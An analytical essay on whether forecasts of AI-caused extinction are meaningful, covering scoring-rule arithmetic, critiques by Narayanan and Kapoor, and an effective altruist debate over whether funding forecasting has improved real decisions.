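A forecaster can defend a probability by counting past cases. In Narayanan and Kapoor's example, a car insurer's estimate of risk might vary by 20% depending on which drivers it compares, but that is accurate enough to set premiums. Tetlock extends the method to events that look unique. No country had left the euro by 2015, but someone forecasting a Greek exit could start from how often negotiations fail, or how often countries withdraw from international agreements. For AI, people have tried comparisons with animal extinctions, the industrial revolution and accidents that killed many people. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that none of these helps to estimate whether anyone will build superintelligent AI or lose control of it.

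A forecaster can also reason from a theory. Nobody has recorded an asteroid impact that ended a civilisation, but astronomers have observed thousands of small impacts and can work out how much rarer the large ones are. Data from nuclear weapons tests help them calculate how large an impact would have to be to throw up enough dust to ruin farming worldwide. The nearest equivalent for AI is a set of estimates, based on the human brain, of how much computing power human-level AI would need. These rest on much shakier assumptions and have no bearing on whether people could control such a system.

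Without past cases or a theory, a forecaster can only ask people to trust her judgment because of her record. Narayanan and Kapoor ask readers to imagine an excellent election forecaster who announces, without evidence, that aliens will land within a year. Her record would not make the landing any more believable. They also read the explanations that participants gave in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament and found speculation instead of models. In one explanation, an AI cools the planet because computers run faster in the cold, and accidentally wipes out humanity. In another, an AI looks for resources in space and leaves the Earth alone.

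The paper concedes that no reference class is ever clearly the right one, and that AI differs from geopolitics only in degree. But the difference is large enough that a forecaster's record in geopolitics can't show that their extinction estimate is reliable.

### A trillion questions, or a hundred thousand

Narayanan and Kapoor imagine two forecasters, F and G, to show that even an ideal record would not help. The true probabilities of the events they forecast are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and both forecasters know them. F always states the true probability. G does too, except that she never goes below 1%, so she gives 1% to an event with a one-in-a-million chance. Narayanan and Kapoor estimate that each would have to make about a hundred million forecasts for F to have a 95% chance of the better logarithmic score, and about a trillion for the same chance of the better Brier score. They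 conclude that nobody could ever detect a habit of overestimating tail risks.

The trillion comes from comparing F's average advantage with the luck in the scores. Let q be G's lowest forecast, 0.01. When the true probability p is below q, G's expected Brier score is worse than F's by (q − p)². Averaged over all questions, F's advantage is

∫₀^q (q − p)² dp = q³/3 ≈ 0.00000033

Scores on single questions vary far more than this. Narayanan and Kapoor put the variance at about 0.1. The number of questions needed is roughly the variance divided by the square of the advantage, or 0.1 / (0.00000033)², which is about a trillion.

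However, this calculation assumes that F and G answer different questions, so that either might simply get a luckier set. In a tournament, everyone can answer the same ones. F and G then give identical forecasts on 99% of the questions, and their scores on those cancel out. On the rest, G gains about 2(q − p) over F if the unlikely event happens, which has probability p. The variance of the gap between their scores is therefore about

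∫₀^q p × 4(q − p)² dp = q⁴/3

and the number of questions needed is

N = 1.645² × (q⁴/3) / (q³/3)² = 1.645² × 3/q² ≈ 81,000

Here 1.645 is the number of standard deviations that leaves a 5% chance of the wrong result. The result depends on a handful of unlikely events, but the formula assumes that luck follows a bell curve. Correcting for this raises the answer to about 100,000 questions, so the figure of a trillion is about ten million times too high for forecasters who share questions. The logarithmic score also loses its advantage, because the same bell-curve formula gives about 108,000 questions for it.

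Only about 1,000 of the 100,000 questions have a true probability below 1%, and the result depends only on these. About five of those events would happen. Gross exaggeration is easier to catch. If G keeps giving 1% to events that have a one-in-a-million chance, then after only about 300 of them fail to happen, the evidence favours the lower figure by twenty to one.

A habit of overestimating tail risks is therefore detectable in principle, but tournaments rarely include the questions that would reveal it. *False Dichotomy Alert* (Tetlock, Lu and Mellers, 2022) confirms that IARPA preferred events with a 10% to 90% chance. F and G would agree on every question in that range, so no number of such questions could distinguish them.

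Earthquake forecasters can test forecasts of rare events more easily, because they can divide a region into thousands of small areas and forecast each one. *Ranking earthquake forecasts using proper scoring rules* (2021) simulates events with a one-in-a-thousand chance in 2,000 to 20,000 such areas. It recommends checking in advance whether the expected amount of data could tell two forecasts apart. Forecasts of extinction fail that check. A record of forecasts on a thousand rare floods, coups and bank failures would be better evidence than anyone has now, but the objection about elections and aliens would still apply. An employee of the Forecasting Research Institute acknowledged that researchers have hardly studied forecasts of very low probabilities, and said the institute was working on it.

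An overall score can also hide how well someone forecasts rare events. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (2025) gives an example with fifty questions about events with a 50% chance and fifty about events with a 5% chance. A forecaster who predicts the rare events perfectly but does no better than a coin flip on the others gets a Brier score of about 0.125. Another who has no special insight into the rare events but does moderately well on the others gets about 0.1 and looks more skilful, because lower scores are better.

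Narayanan and Kapoor worry about people who exaggerate dangers, but the Brier score penalizes dismissing them just as lightly. *The problem with the Brier score* compares forecasts of 0% and 25% for an event with a 10% chance. The 0% forecast gets the better expected score because it is closer, though anyone who relied on it would take no precautions. GJP scored its forecasters this way, so a superforecaster's record doesn't rule out either mistake.

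An unsure forecaster does best under the logarithmic score by reporting the average of the probabilities she considers possible, weighted by how likely she thinks each is. Narayanan and Kapoor are therefore not quite right that the score, which punishes people who dismiss dangers, gives her a reason to report the high end of her range. Suppose she is 90% confident that a risk is one in 10,000, but thinks there is a 10% chance that it is 5%. Her best answer is about 0.5%. This is fifty times the figure she considers most likely, but it is also the figure she should use to decide how much to spend on prevention. Narayanan and Kapoor mention in a footnote that the score rewards the average, though they think the median might be closer to what people mean by a belief.

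### Are the numbers meaningless?

*Why They Disagree* (2025), a study of opinions about AI risk, records two speakers who said that nobody can assign a valid probability to AI doom, because that would require earlier occurrences and a known mechanism. Other sceptical arguments were more common. Five speakers thought other catastrophes mattered more, and four thought that fear of doom leads to harmful restrictions.

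Scott Alexander answered the charge of meaninglessness in his Astral Codex Ten post *In Continued Defense Of Non-Frequentist Probabilities* before Narayanan and Kapoor published their argument. They recommend the post and say they largely agree with it, so although it covers some of the same ground, it doesn't rebut their argument.

Alexander argues that percentages are clearer than verbal descriptions of probability. If a team of experts reports that people are "very unlikely" to reach Mars by 2050, a listener may wonder whether that means as unlikely as reaching Pluto or as unlikely as reaching the Andromeda galaxy. A percentage answers that question, and giving one doesn't imply that the speaker knows a lot. People can likewise answer "no" both to whether vaccines cause autism, which dozens of studies have tested, and to whether drinking monkey blood does, which nobody has ever suggested.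 Anyone who wants to know how much evidence is behind an answer can ask. To make percentages easier to interpret, *Applications of Risk Science to AI Fairness Evaluation* (2026) suggests comparing them with familiar chances such as coin flips and dice rolls.

Alexander's examples show that extinction estimates mean something, and he argues that they should also be treated as probabilities. He points out that when Samotsvety gives a 17% chance that Joe Biden will be impeached, the number has special properties: things the team calls 17% likely happen about 17% of the time, other good forecasters arrive at similar figures, and an oil trader would do better using it than a random number. If critics refuse to call it a probability, he will call it a "shmrobability" and use it in exactly the same way. His own shmrobability that AI will destroy humanity by 2100 is 20%.

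But the 20% has none of the properties that made the 17% useful. Nobody can check its calibration, the median estimates of superforecasters and AI experts differed by a factor of eight, and no trader can profit from being right. Readers learn only what Alexander believes from the 20%, while they also learned something about Biden from the 17%.

Alexander accepts that people should hold probabilities about AI more lightly than other probabilities. He also says that someone who knew nothing about whether AI could destroy the world should say 50%, and that people who reject this figure do so because they know quite a lot. But starting from ignorance gives different answers depending on how someone divides up the possibilities, as Grossi (2025) shows in *What are the odds?*, using a model by the philosophers Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne.

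In the model, humanity survives if any one of four things works out. AI might never become extremely powerful, people might ban the research, powerful AI might have harmless goals, or people might detect and disable dangerous systems. If each has a 50% chance of working when the ones before it have failed, the chance of doom is 0.5⁴, or 6.25%. Grossi then varies the assumptions:

| Assumption | Chance of doom |
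|---|---|
| Four independent chances of survival | 6.25% |
| Some detection methods rely on AI that has harmless goals | 9.4% |
| Some also rely on a research ban | 10.4% |
| The original four, plus one chance nobody has thought of | 3.1% |
| The original four, plus four chances nobody has thought of | 0.39% |

None of these figures is based on evidence about AI, yet 0.39% is almost exactly the superforecasters' median and 10.4% is very close to Ord's estimate. Grossi concludes that there is no sensible basis for a particular number, or even a range, because of unknown possibilities.

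That conclusion is stronger than Narayanan and Kapoor's, and it applies best to people whose only basis for assigning probabilities is indifference among the possibilities. Carlsmith gave reasons for his figures instead of assigning 50% by default. But he also had to choose the steps, and Grossi's results show how much can depend on that choice. One effective altruist has compared assigning probabilities too early to calculating poker odds before learning the rules.

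### Finding out where people disagree

A Metaculus employee replied to Narayanan and Kapoor that numbers are useful even for unprecedented events, because people can use them to see where they disagree and how they respond to news. The employee imagines two people, one who puts the risk from AI at one in a million and one who puts it at 10%. Both then learn that an AI-assisted cyberattack has shut down the American power grid for a day. The sceptic, who had given such an attack a 1% chance, raises her estimate of the risk from AI to one in a thousand. The worried person, who had given it an 80% chance, moves only from 10% to 10.2%.

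The sceptic's estimates are inconsistent. If she gives the attack a 1% chance, and would put the risk of extinction at one in a thousand after it, then that route alone contributes 0.01 × 0.001, or one in 100,000, so her total can't be one in a million. This is presumably a slip, but it supports the employee's case, because nobody could have noticed the contradiction if she had only called the attack "unlikely" and extinction "extremely unlikely".

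The employee's real example is Russia's invasion of Ukraine. The Metaculus community put the chance at 34% in mid-December 2021, 45% in late January and 70% on 11 February. In the same weeks, news readers could find one headline saying Russia probably wouldn't invade and another saying it would not. Russia invaded on 24 February. The published probability made it easy to follow how opinion was changing, but this was a question that resolved within three months.

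Narayanan and Kapoor could accept most of this, since they don't object to forecasting extinction as an academic activity. They also support forecasts of AI milestones if the milestones matter. When they wrote, more than 1,300 people on Metaculus gave a 96% chance that machines would match human intelligence before 2040. Narayanan and Kapoor agreed with that forecast, but only because the question defined intelligence by performance on graduate exams in mathematics, physics and computer science. They thought exam results were weak evidence of whether AI could replace workers.

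The employee hoped that forecasters who are right about AI's progress would also turn out to understand its dangers better. The persuasion tournament's first results gave no sign of this, but the Forecasting Research Institute can test it over eight years instead of three once the next set of questions resolves in 2030.

### Who makes the estimates

Narayanan and Kapoor give several reasons to expect estimates of AI risk to be too high. Many people become AI researchers because they believe AI can change the world, and they may reasonably fear such a powerful technology too. Members of the AI-safety community constantly hear arguments that AI is dangerous, and a high p(doom) has become a way to show commitment to the cause. Forecasting also attracts people who already worry about extinction. A few elections would expose a shared bias towards incumbents among election forecasters, but no results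 will correct a shared bias about extinction. Argument doesn't seem to correct it either, since Karger and colleagues found that neither side in the persuasion tournament materially changed the other's views.

Some evidence supports this. In February 2026, 59 people attending a summit for leading figures in existential risk and AI safety gave a median probability of 25% for human extinction or permanent disempowerment by 2100. Sempere, who knows these circles well, has written that the social pressure in his own circle makes him uneasy. But people who already believe the risk is that high have good reason to attend such a summit, so the survey can't show whether they became worried before or after joining the community.

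The argument doesn't fit superforecasters well. Few of those in the persuasion tournament had been to an effective altruist meetup, and they gave much lower estimates than the experts. Their measured errors about AI also came from expecting too little progress, not too much. That doesn't prove they underestimate the risk of extinction, but it makes it odd to discuss only reasons forecasts might be too high.

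Narayanan and Kapoor deliberately leave out the opposite biases because they find the arguments for them less persuasive and believe that anyone who wants to restrict other people's freedom carries the burden of proof. That burden of proof may be a good rule for governments, but it doesn't help a reader who just wants to know how large the risk is.

### What governments owe the public

The burden of proof follows from the liberal democratic principle that the state should not limit people's freedom because of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject. A racing tipster can offer odds on the Kentucky Derby without giving reasons, and people are free to ignore them. But a government that forbids companies to release AI models openly takes something away from people who would have used the models, so it owes those people an explanation. An accurate forecast would not be enough to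 justify the ban if neither the forecaster nor the government could explain it.

Narayanan and Kapoor argue that the state should not restrict people on the basis of beliefs they can reasonably reject. This argument is separate from the one about accuracy, and in some ways better. But the principle also creates a difficulty for governments that leave AI alone. People who reasonably fear AI must live with whatever the companies build, though they haven't agreed to the risk. If the state allows the work because it believes the danger is small, it relies on a belief they reject. The principle doesn't settle how much risk some people may impose on others.

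One reader of their essay argued that a government judging a law needs to know how much the law would lower the risk, which p(doom) doesn't measure. Forecasters can estimate the danger from asteroids if nobody does anything, and how much a space mission would reduce it. But there is no obvious version of doing nothing about AI, because companies try to make their products controllable as part of selling them. The reader thought this made probabilities of AI extinction useless. Another reader doubted that commercial motives offered much protection, since factory farmers also have a reason to keep cows alive, but nobody expects them to treat the cows well.

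The problem is real, but it is mainly a reason to ask forecasters for two estimates of the risk, one with a particular law and one without it. Both would still be matters of judgment, but the difference between them would at least be relevant to the decision about the law.

### Uncertainty in both directions

Narayanan and Kapoor recommend policies that make sense across a range of risk estimates and help on balance even if the risk is negligible. They oppose restricting AI development, which they say is unnecessary and likely to increase the risk. Several readers pointed out that if nobody can estimate the risk, it is hard to see how Narayanan and Kapoor can know that restrictions would increase it. These readers also thought that a good policy should work if the risk turns out to be high. The Metaculus employee asked how much the restrictions would increase the risk.

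The two authors kept to this approach in a later essay, *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute. They write that they have not tried to quantify probabilities, and they recommend that governments reduce uncertainty and make society more resilient. They also predict that drastic measures to control superintelligent AI would make matters much worse. Yet they call their picture of the future the "median outcome", which is a claim about probability.

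*Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) draws the opposite lesson from expert disagreement. The AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yann LeCun assess the danger so differently that at least one group of leading experts must be fundamentally wrong. The paper suggests that more drastic steps may be necessary because nobody knows which group that is.

Ignorance alone can't justify drastic steps either. Tetlock, Lu and Mellers made this point in 2022 in reply to the risk analyst Nassim Taleb and his colleagues, who had called superforecasting a "masquerade" because tournaments can't measure tail risks. Tetlock and colleagues agreed that the benefit of their methods probably falls towards zero as events become rarer, and said nobody knew how quickly. But they argued that precaution also depends on probabilities. If a government acts on every story about disaster, anyone with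 enough imagination can block genetically modified crops or the Large Hadron Collider. To decide which stories to ignore, officials have to judge how likely each one is, even if they never state a probability.

They illustrated the trade-off with approximate figures for questions like IARPA's. To catch 84% of the events that happen, superforecasters have to accept false alarms on 50% of those that don't, and ordinary forecasters on 67%. To catch 99%, even superforecasters have to accept false alarms on 90%. More accurate forecasters can give policymakers better options, but choosing how many false alarms to tolerate is a value judgment.

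That choice depends on how bad the disaster would be. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) points out that multiplying a probability by a loss requires a value for humanity's future, and people do not agree on one. Some people in the AI-safety community include everyone who might ever live in the loss. If the loss is large enough, any probability above zero will justify almost anything. Narayanan and Kapoor compare this reasoning to Pascal's wager, the argument that even a tiny chance of eternal damnation is reason enough to believe in God.

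The philosopher David Thorstad thinks many effective altruists overestimate existential risk, and in Bio(un)ethical's *#18 David Thorstad* he discusses population dynamics as one source of the error. He has also argued that high estimates of risk weaken the case for treating extinction as overwhelmingly important. Suppose that every century of human life has the same value, v, and carries the same extinction risk, r. The expected value of the future is then

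v(1 − r) + v(1 − r)² + … = v(1 − r)/r

If people remove all of this century's risk and leave later centuries as they were, the expected value of the future rises to v/r. The gain is exactly v, the value of one century, whatever the risk. At 20% a century, the expected future grows from four centuries to five, and at 1% it grows from 99 to 100. Saving the world once adds only one century because another disaster will probably come later. A century of human life is still worth a great deal of effort to protect, but people who put a far higher value on saving the world once have to assume that humanity will be much safer after the next century or so. Some people concerned about AI believe this, but it is a further forecast that nobody can check.

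### Reporting what nobody knows

Most of those who produce extinction estimates, including Carlsmith and the Forecasting Research Institute, have been open about their uncertainty. Others often repeat the numbers without these caveats, and can introduce a scenario such as *AI 2027* by citing a forecaster's ranking without saying what the ranking measured.

Narayanan and Kapoor give the example of Lina Khan, then chair of the US Federal Trade Commission, who described herself as a techno-optimist because her p(doom) was only 15%. They would reserve "techno-optimist" for people whose figure is about a thousand times lower. They argue that experts turn vague fears into precise-looking numbers, which policymakers then turn back into vague fears. The anecdote shows that officials can interpret a number very differently from experts. It is weak evidence that forecasts have distorted policy, and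 the essay doesn't identify any law that resulted from a forecast. Narayanan and Kapoor hold policymakers responsible for avoiding such mistakes. They praise the persuasion tournament for publishing its forecasters' reasoning, and say governments should ignore surveys that report only researchers' combined answers.

Decimal places can make a forecaster seem more knowledgeable. One effective altruist published a p(doom) of 3.38% and raised it to 17.42% a year later, partly because they had decided that the adjustments behind the first figure were completely wrong. The decimals came from multiplying guesses together.

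*Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk* (Lohn, 2026), a brief for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, proposes reporting ignorance separately. Suppose a die has three visible faces, one with a star and two blank, and three hidden faces. Going by the visible faces, someone might put the probability of rolling a star at 1/3. But only one of the six faces definitely has a star, so the evidence supports a "Belief" of 1/6. Up to four faces could have one, which gives a "Plausibility" of 4/6. The gap between Belief and Plausibility measures how much the person doesn't know.

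For AI, Lohn divides an expert's view into certainty that a catastrophe will happen (C), certainty that it won't (N), and ignorance, which together add up to 1. The probability is C / (C + N). Lohn shows that the sceptics and worried experts in the Forecasting Research Institute's follow-up study could in theory have agreed completely about the evidence for catastrophe:

| | Certain it will happen | Certain it won't | Ignorance | Probability |
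|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sceptics | 0.0005 | 0.4995 | 0.5 | 0.1% |
| Worried experts | 0.0005 | 0.0015 | 0.998 | 25% |

On these invented figures, the groups would disagree only about how strong the evidence against catastrophe is. Lohn doesn't think they believed this, because their written arguments suggest they also disagreed about the evidence for catastrophe. But nobody had asked them questions that would have shown whether they did.

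One problem with the method is that its results depend heavily on how much of each expert's doubt is ignorance. Suppose two independent experts say they are 15% and 20% certain of a catastrophe. If the rest of each expert's view is ignorance, their combined Belief is 32%. If the rest is certainty that no catastrophe will happen, it is 4.2% by one standard rule and 3% by another. Lohn also admits that experts would still be trying to quantify the unknowable, and that they have had more practice with probabilities. Nor would the results necessarily favour caution about regulation, because high ignorance means high Plausibility, which Lohn expects could lead to more aggressive policies.

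Lohn suggests that when an expert gives officials a p(doom), the officials should also ask how strong the evidence is that the catastrophe will happen, and how strong the evidence is that it won't. This is the simplest part of the proposal, and officials could adopt it without the mathematics.

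## Has forecasting improved decisions? The dispute inside effective altruism, 2021–2026

A forecast can be accurate and properly caveated but still useless to its recipient if it can't change their decision. Suppose a foundation is considering a $1 million grant that will do $2 million worth of good if the project succeeds and none if it fails. The grant is worth making if the chance of success is above 50%, and the staff put it at 60%. If they hire forecasters who will say either 55% or 65%, they will make the grant either way, so the forecast is worth nothing. Now suppose the forecasters are well calibrated and equally likely to say 40% or 80%. Half the time, they will stop a grant with an expected loss of $200,000, so the forecast is worth $100,000 on average before subtracting their fee.

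Effective altruists have argued since at least 2021 about how often forecasts change a decision in this way.

### Early doubts

Eli Lifland, who later co-wrote *AI 2027*, raised the problem in 2021 after about a year and a half of forecasting on Metaculus and similar sites. He thought crowd forecasts ought to help people choose causes and plan AI safety work, but he knew of few cases where they had. The city of El Paso and the Virginia Department of Health had found Metaculus's COVID forecasts useful. The US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention had also received them, though Lifland didn't know whether it had acted on them.

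Lifland wrote that a crowd forecast matters only if someone asks a question that bears on a decision, forecasters answer it well enough to be trusted, and the decision-maker is willing to listen. He doubted that unwillingness to listen was the main obstacle within effective altruism, because he had seen organisations that were keen to use forecasts get poor ones. Open Philanthropy paid for a Metaculus tournament on AI progress that attracted only 25 to 35 forecasters per question, and most of the work felt to Lifland like extending trend lines. When the organisers required forecasters to post three comments, they generally wrote very short ones. When the research group Rethink Priorities asked questions about animal welfare, its own question writer wrote most of the comments.

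Lifland blamed Metaculus's scoring, which gave roughly equal weight to every question. To climb the leaderboard, he had spent months forecasting everything due to resolve within eighteen months. He later thought he should have studied a few important questions in depth. He had also stopped explaining his forecasts, because when he did, other people moved towards them and he lost his lead. As a result, decision-makers got a number without the reasoning. *The rationale-shaped hole at the heart of forecasting* makes a similar complaint about work for AI companies. DeepMind and OpenAI hired forecasters, who probably had good discussions with the companies' experts, but outsiders can learn little from what was published.

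One of his remedies was to find a person who expects transformative AI by 2030 and another who expects it after 2100, work out which near-term event they disagree about, and ask forecasters about it. The Forecasting Research Institute later tried something similar with its sceptics and worried experts, with little success.

In 2022 an EA Forum writer questioned whether even good AI forecasts were worth the effort. The Future Fund had offered up to $1.5 million for work that substantially changed its probabilities for the arrival of AGI and for an AI catastrophe. The writer feared that the prize would draw people away from trying to make AI safe, since even perfect predictions about AGI would not by themselves make it safer. Forecasts can help researchers choose between approaches to alignment, but the writer suspected that the choice depends more on whether an approach is technically sound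 than on when AGI arrives.

One reader replied that a much higher estimate of the risk might lead the Future Fund to spend almost all its money on AI, a huge change. Both points seem right. A funder dividing a large budget may be close to a threshold where a different estimate would change the split, while an alignment researcher would probably do the same work whether the risk is 10% or 40%. The writer soon came to think that the details of each case would usually outweigh these general arguments.

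### Open Philanthropy scores itself

Open Philanthropy was well placed to learn whether forecasts help, because its staff were making them about their own grants. According to *Internal Forecasts*, they began recording probabilities in early 2016 to see which predictions their decisions relied on and check them later. Each grant write-up has an optional section for predictions. One employee gave a 70% chance that a grantee would have staff in at least two more European countries by January 2018, and another gave an 80% chance that Open Philanthropy would want to renew a grant.

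*How Accurate Are Our Predictions?* (Prieto, 2022) counted 2,850 of these predictions by March 2022. Of the 1,345 that were ready to score, staff had marked 743 as true or false. Calibration was reasonable over most of the range. Events in the lowest group, which staff had given 6% on average, happened 12% of the time. Predictions above 90% came true only slightly more than half the time, but there were only eight. A reader noticed that the small errors elsewhere also tended towards overconfidence. Prieto then fitted a line to the calibration chart, where a slope of 1 would be perfect, and got a 95% confidence interval for the slope from 0.77 to just under 1.

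The overall Brier score was 0.217 on the one-sided scale, against 0.25 for always saying 50%. About half of the predictions came true, so variability accounts for 0.25. Prieto puts discrimination at 0.037, which leaves a calibration error of about 0.004:

0.217 ≈ 0.004 − 0.037 + 0.25

Better calibration could therefore barely improve the score. The staff's weakness was in telling which predictions would come true. Someone would achieve the same discrimination by sorting the predictions into two equal piles, with 69% coming true in one and 31% in the other.

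That is a modest result, but the staff spent only seconds or minutes on most predictions. For comparison, GJP's untrained volunteers scored 0.21 in their first year, though they answered different questions and could update their predictions. Open Philanthropy's longer-range predictions were about as accurate as its shorter ones. Prieto suspects this is because people attempted long-range predictions only about things that looked predictable.

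The employee who wrote a prediction usually also scored it, which allows the same biases as Alexander's yearly lists. A reader suggested having a colleague pick the questions, which would also make them more relevant to the decision. Open Philanthropy was already trying this, but Prieto expected it to be hard to expand because busy people would have to give the colleague a lot of confidential background.

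The forecasts' effect on grants mattered more than their accuracy to anyone who wanted to know whether the practice was worth doing. When a reader asked about that effect, Prieto was not sure and said he would have to defer to the decision-makers. He thought of the predictions as one piece of evidence among others. The reader also wondered whether staff might inflate a probability to sell a grant, which would help explain why predictions given more than a 90% chance had failed.

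The database can't answer either question, because Open Philanthropy entered predictions only after it approved a grant. To find out whether low probabilities led Open Philanthropy to reject bad proposals, someone would need the predictions for proposals it didn't approve, and some idea of how those projects would have turned out.

### GiveWell's forecasts

GiveWell's *Making Predictions about Our Grants* (2024) covers 660 forecasts made between 2021 and 2023, of which 198 had resolved. Its staff were slightly overconfident too. More usefully, they noticed that some forecasts were about analyses they never got round to doing. In January 2022 they gave a 60% chance that by April 2023 they would rate a water-treatment programme at least six to eight times as cost-effective as handing out cash. By then, they had too little new data to update the rating. GiveWell concluded that it and the organisations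 it works with are often too optimistic about timelines, a lesson a funder can apply to its next grant. It also concluded that it still had a lot to do before forecasting would be worthwhile for its researchers.

In early 2025 GiveWell had a more urgent use for forecasts, because the US government was cutting foreign aid and nobody knew how far the cuts would go. GiveWell (2025) asked several groups for forecasts about total US spending on global health and the next fundraising round of the Global Fund, which fights AIDS, tuberculosis and malaria.

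| Group | US health aid in 2026, as a share of 2024 | Global Fund money raised, as a share of its request |
|---|---|---|
| Outside experts | 52% (range 20–85%) | 59% |
| Superforecasters | 52% (roughly 18–73%) | 83% |
| GiveWell staff | 36% (range 10–80%) | 66% |
| Metaculus users | 71% (four people) | 79% |

GiveWell and Open Philanthropy paid Good Judgment $144,000 for the superforecasters' answers to six questions, or $24,000 each. On total aid, the superforecasters' central estimate matched the experts' average. On the Global Fund, the two groups differed by 24 percentage points, or more than $4 billion. GiveWell decided not to put much weight on any specific number and planned to use the forecasts alongside other information. It took them to mean that large cuts were plausible and that nobody could predict the cuts with confidence. The forecasts may have helped GiveWell plan, but in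 its account it doesn't identify a grant that they changed.

### Abramovitch's case against funding

In April 2026, a few weeks after Coefficient Giving closed its Forecasting Fund, Marcus Abramovitch argued in *Forecasting is Way Overrated, and We Should Stop Funding It* that effective altruists should stop paying for forecasting. He had spent about a year as the top-ranked trader on Manifold and had made a five-figure sum on the real-money market Polymarket, so he stood to gain status if people valued forecasting.

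His first complaint was that people ask how forecasting could improve decisions, when they should start with a problem and look for the best tool. He compared them to cryptocurrency enthusiasts looking for something to do with a blockchain. He also argued that hits-based giving, in which a donor backs many long shots and expects a few big successes to make up for the failures, requires the donor to stop when the successes don't come. Effective altruists had spent a large sum on forecasting (he said nearly $100 million, though about $50 million is a better estimate), and he could not find a decision that forecasting had demonstrably improved. For other causes, he could point to hundreds of millions of hens living outside cages and about 200,000 people alive because of the Against Malaria Foundation.

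Abramovitch argued that forecasting kept being funded because it had become part of effective altruist and rationalist culture, like living in group houses. He added that forecasting is fun and that, because it resembles research, people can spend hours moving a market from 57% to 53% and feel that they have improved the world's understanding. If forecasts were valuable, he argued, donors would mostly pay forecasters to answer important questions and would spend much less on websites and software.

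At Abramovitch's figure of $5,000 to save a child's life, $50 million would have saved about 10,000 children. But as a commenter on *Forecasting is Way Overrated, and We Should Stop Funding It* pointed out, most of the money came from budgets for AI and other long-term risks, and would probably not have bought bed nets. Bed nets and cage-free campaigns are also unusually easy to measure, and few think tanks could pass the same test. These objections weaken the comparison, but they don't provide the evidence that Abramovitch found missing.

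### Rosenberg's reply

Josh Rosenberg, the chief executive of the Forecasting Research Institute, began a long reply by disclosing his conflict of interest. He agreed with many of the criticisms, but thought forecasting had already done more good than Abramovitch believed and would do more in future.

Rosenberg said that most of the institute's influence on particular decisions was confidential. He said the institute had informed AI companies' scaling policies, which set out the safeguards a company will have in place as its models become more capable. It had also advised senior US national security officials, and its research had informed work at American and British agencies. The public examples he gave were citations in the International AI Safety Report and the *New York Times*, and a grant programme for AI benchmarks that the institute had partly inspired. He thought the institute should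 be compared with policy institutes and public data sources such as Our World in Data, whose benefits are also widely spread and hard to measure.

Rosenberg acknowledged that the forecasters had underestimated AI progress and that the institute had not yet identified which experts people should trust. He said forecasts worked best alongside a detailed report on the subject, but often nobody had written one. Few of the institute's panelists expected AI to transform the world within years, so its surveys could not properly test that view against more gradual ones. The institute was also still struggling to match its forecasts of policies' effects to what officials needed to know. Overall, he thought the impact of forecasting research had been "far from the dream I've long had for it".

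Abramovitch answered that people tend to overrate the work that pays them, and that Rosenberg should allow for this. He offered to sign a non-disclosure agreement so he could look at the private cases. He asked the institute to estimate how much money each changed decision was worth and how much more likely its work had made the change. He also asked Rosenberg when, if ever, it would be reasonable to give up. Rosenberg said that the institute had shown its case studies to its funders, who judged their value. That is better than no scrutiny, but the funders are not disinterested, because they had chosen to back the institute.

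Another commenter said that Rosenberg's reply relied mostly on arguments about AI, so the institute should be judged against other AI safety projects, which the commenter thought was a harder test. Rosenberg broadly accepted the comparison. He argued that someone in AI safety has to measure risks and timelines so that others can direct their work better, and that this deserves a small share of the budget. That is a reasonable case for funding some forecasting, though it depends on other projects using the measurements.

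A Founders Pledge employee, a superforecaster who has investigated forecasting grants, thought it was too early to judge the field. That argument is more convincing for the institute, which was a little over three years old, than for the websites, since Metaculus had been running for more than a decade. Two years earlier, a commenter on *New Open Philanthropy grantmaking program* had called Metaculus and INFER underwhelming for the money, judging by their publicly visible effect on decisions.

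### Decisions that people can name

The benchmark programme is the best-documented case of forecasting research influencing a funder. In the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, participants expected AI to reach top scores on most existing benchmarks within a few years. They also disagreed about AI's effects for reasons that had little to do with benchmark scores. Rosenberg had heard that these findings played a part in Open Philanthropy's decision to fund better tests, and the programme's public write-up cites the tournament. AI reached those scores sooner than participants had expected, which strengthened the case for harder tests. It is unclear whether Open Philanthropy, also the institute's main funder, would have started the programme without the tournament.

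A smaller example came from Lighthaven, a conference venue in Berkeley run by the team behind LessWrong. One LessWrong user used prediction markets on nuclear war to set the threshold for evacuating the site and to decide how many emergency bags to keep there. The same user built a website that would text subscribers if the market probability of a nuclear launch rose above 90%. The link between forecasts and decisions is clear in this case, but nobody has had to evacuate, so the plan is untested.

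Another user warned that such markets are biased, because a trader who bets on nuclear war may be unable to spend the winnings. If a quarter of nuclear attacks would make money worthless, and traders ignore those cases, the market would put a true risk of 1% at about 0.75%. An evacuation plan could allow for an error that small.

Eva Vivalt, an economist involved in the Social Science Prediction Platform, described a less dramatic use. Before running an experiment, researchers have to decide how many people to include, and that depends on how large an effect they expect. For a standard comparison of two groups, with an 80% chance of detecting a real effect, each group needs about

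n = 15.7 / d²

people, where d is the expected effect in standard deviations. If the researchers expect an effect of 0.2, they need about 390 people per group. If good forecasts suggest 0.1, they need about 1,570, and an experiment with 390 would have only a 29% chance of finding the effect. Vivalt said she would no longer run an experiment without forecasts. In this case a number feeds directly into a choice, and the cost of getting it wrong is easy to calculate. But it concerns social science experiments, which are a long way from the questions that attracted most of the money.

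People also disagreed about whether the decisions that changed had improved. One commenter thought that research into the difficulty of growing meat from cells had redirected millions of dollars towards more promising work for animals, such as cage-free campaigns. Another doubted that the research had moved people in the right direction.

### Private advice, citations and careers

Like Rosenberg, a member of the Swift Centre claimed influence they couldn't describe, writing that the centre had informed decisions at leading AI companies and was advising a British minister's team on a central policy. The member agreed that most of the money for forecasting had gone to the wrong things, websites and research, and thought donors had never paid for what works, which is helping institutions with actual decisions. The claims of influence may well be true, but outsiders can't tell whether the minister's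 team changed its policy as a result. Even if a company did change its safety policy, the change might be for the worse.

Citations are easy to check, but they show only that someone found a number worth repeating. Journalists also repeated Metaculus dates without giving the criteria. Rosenberg's better example was career choice. The career-advice organisation 80,000 Hours takes forecasts of AI's arrival into account, so these forecasts affect what some people do with their working lives. Whether those people chose better depends on whether the forecasts were right. In 2025 many forecasters moved their dates for AGI later, and in 2026 they moved them earlier again, so people who planned a career around a particular year may have had to replan twice.

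### Better thinking and finding talent

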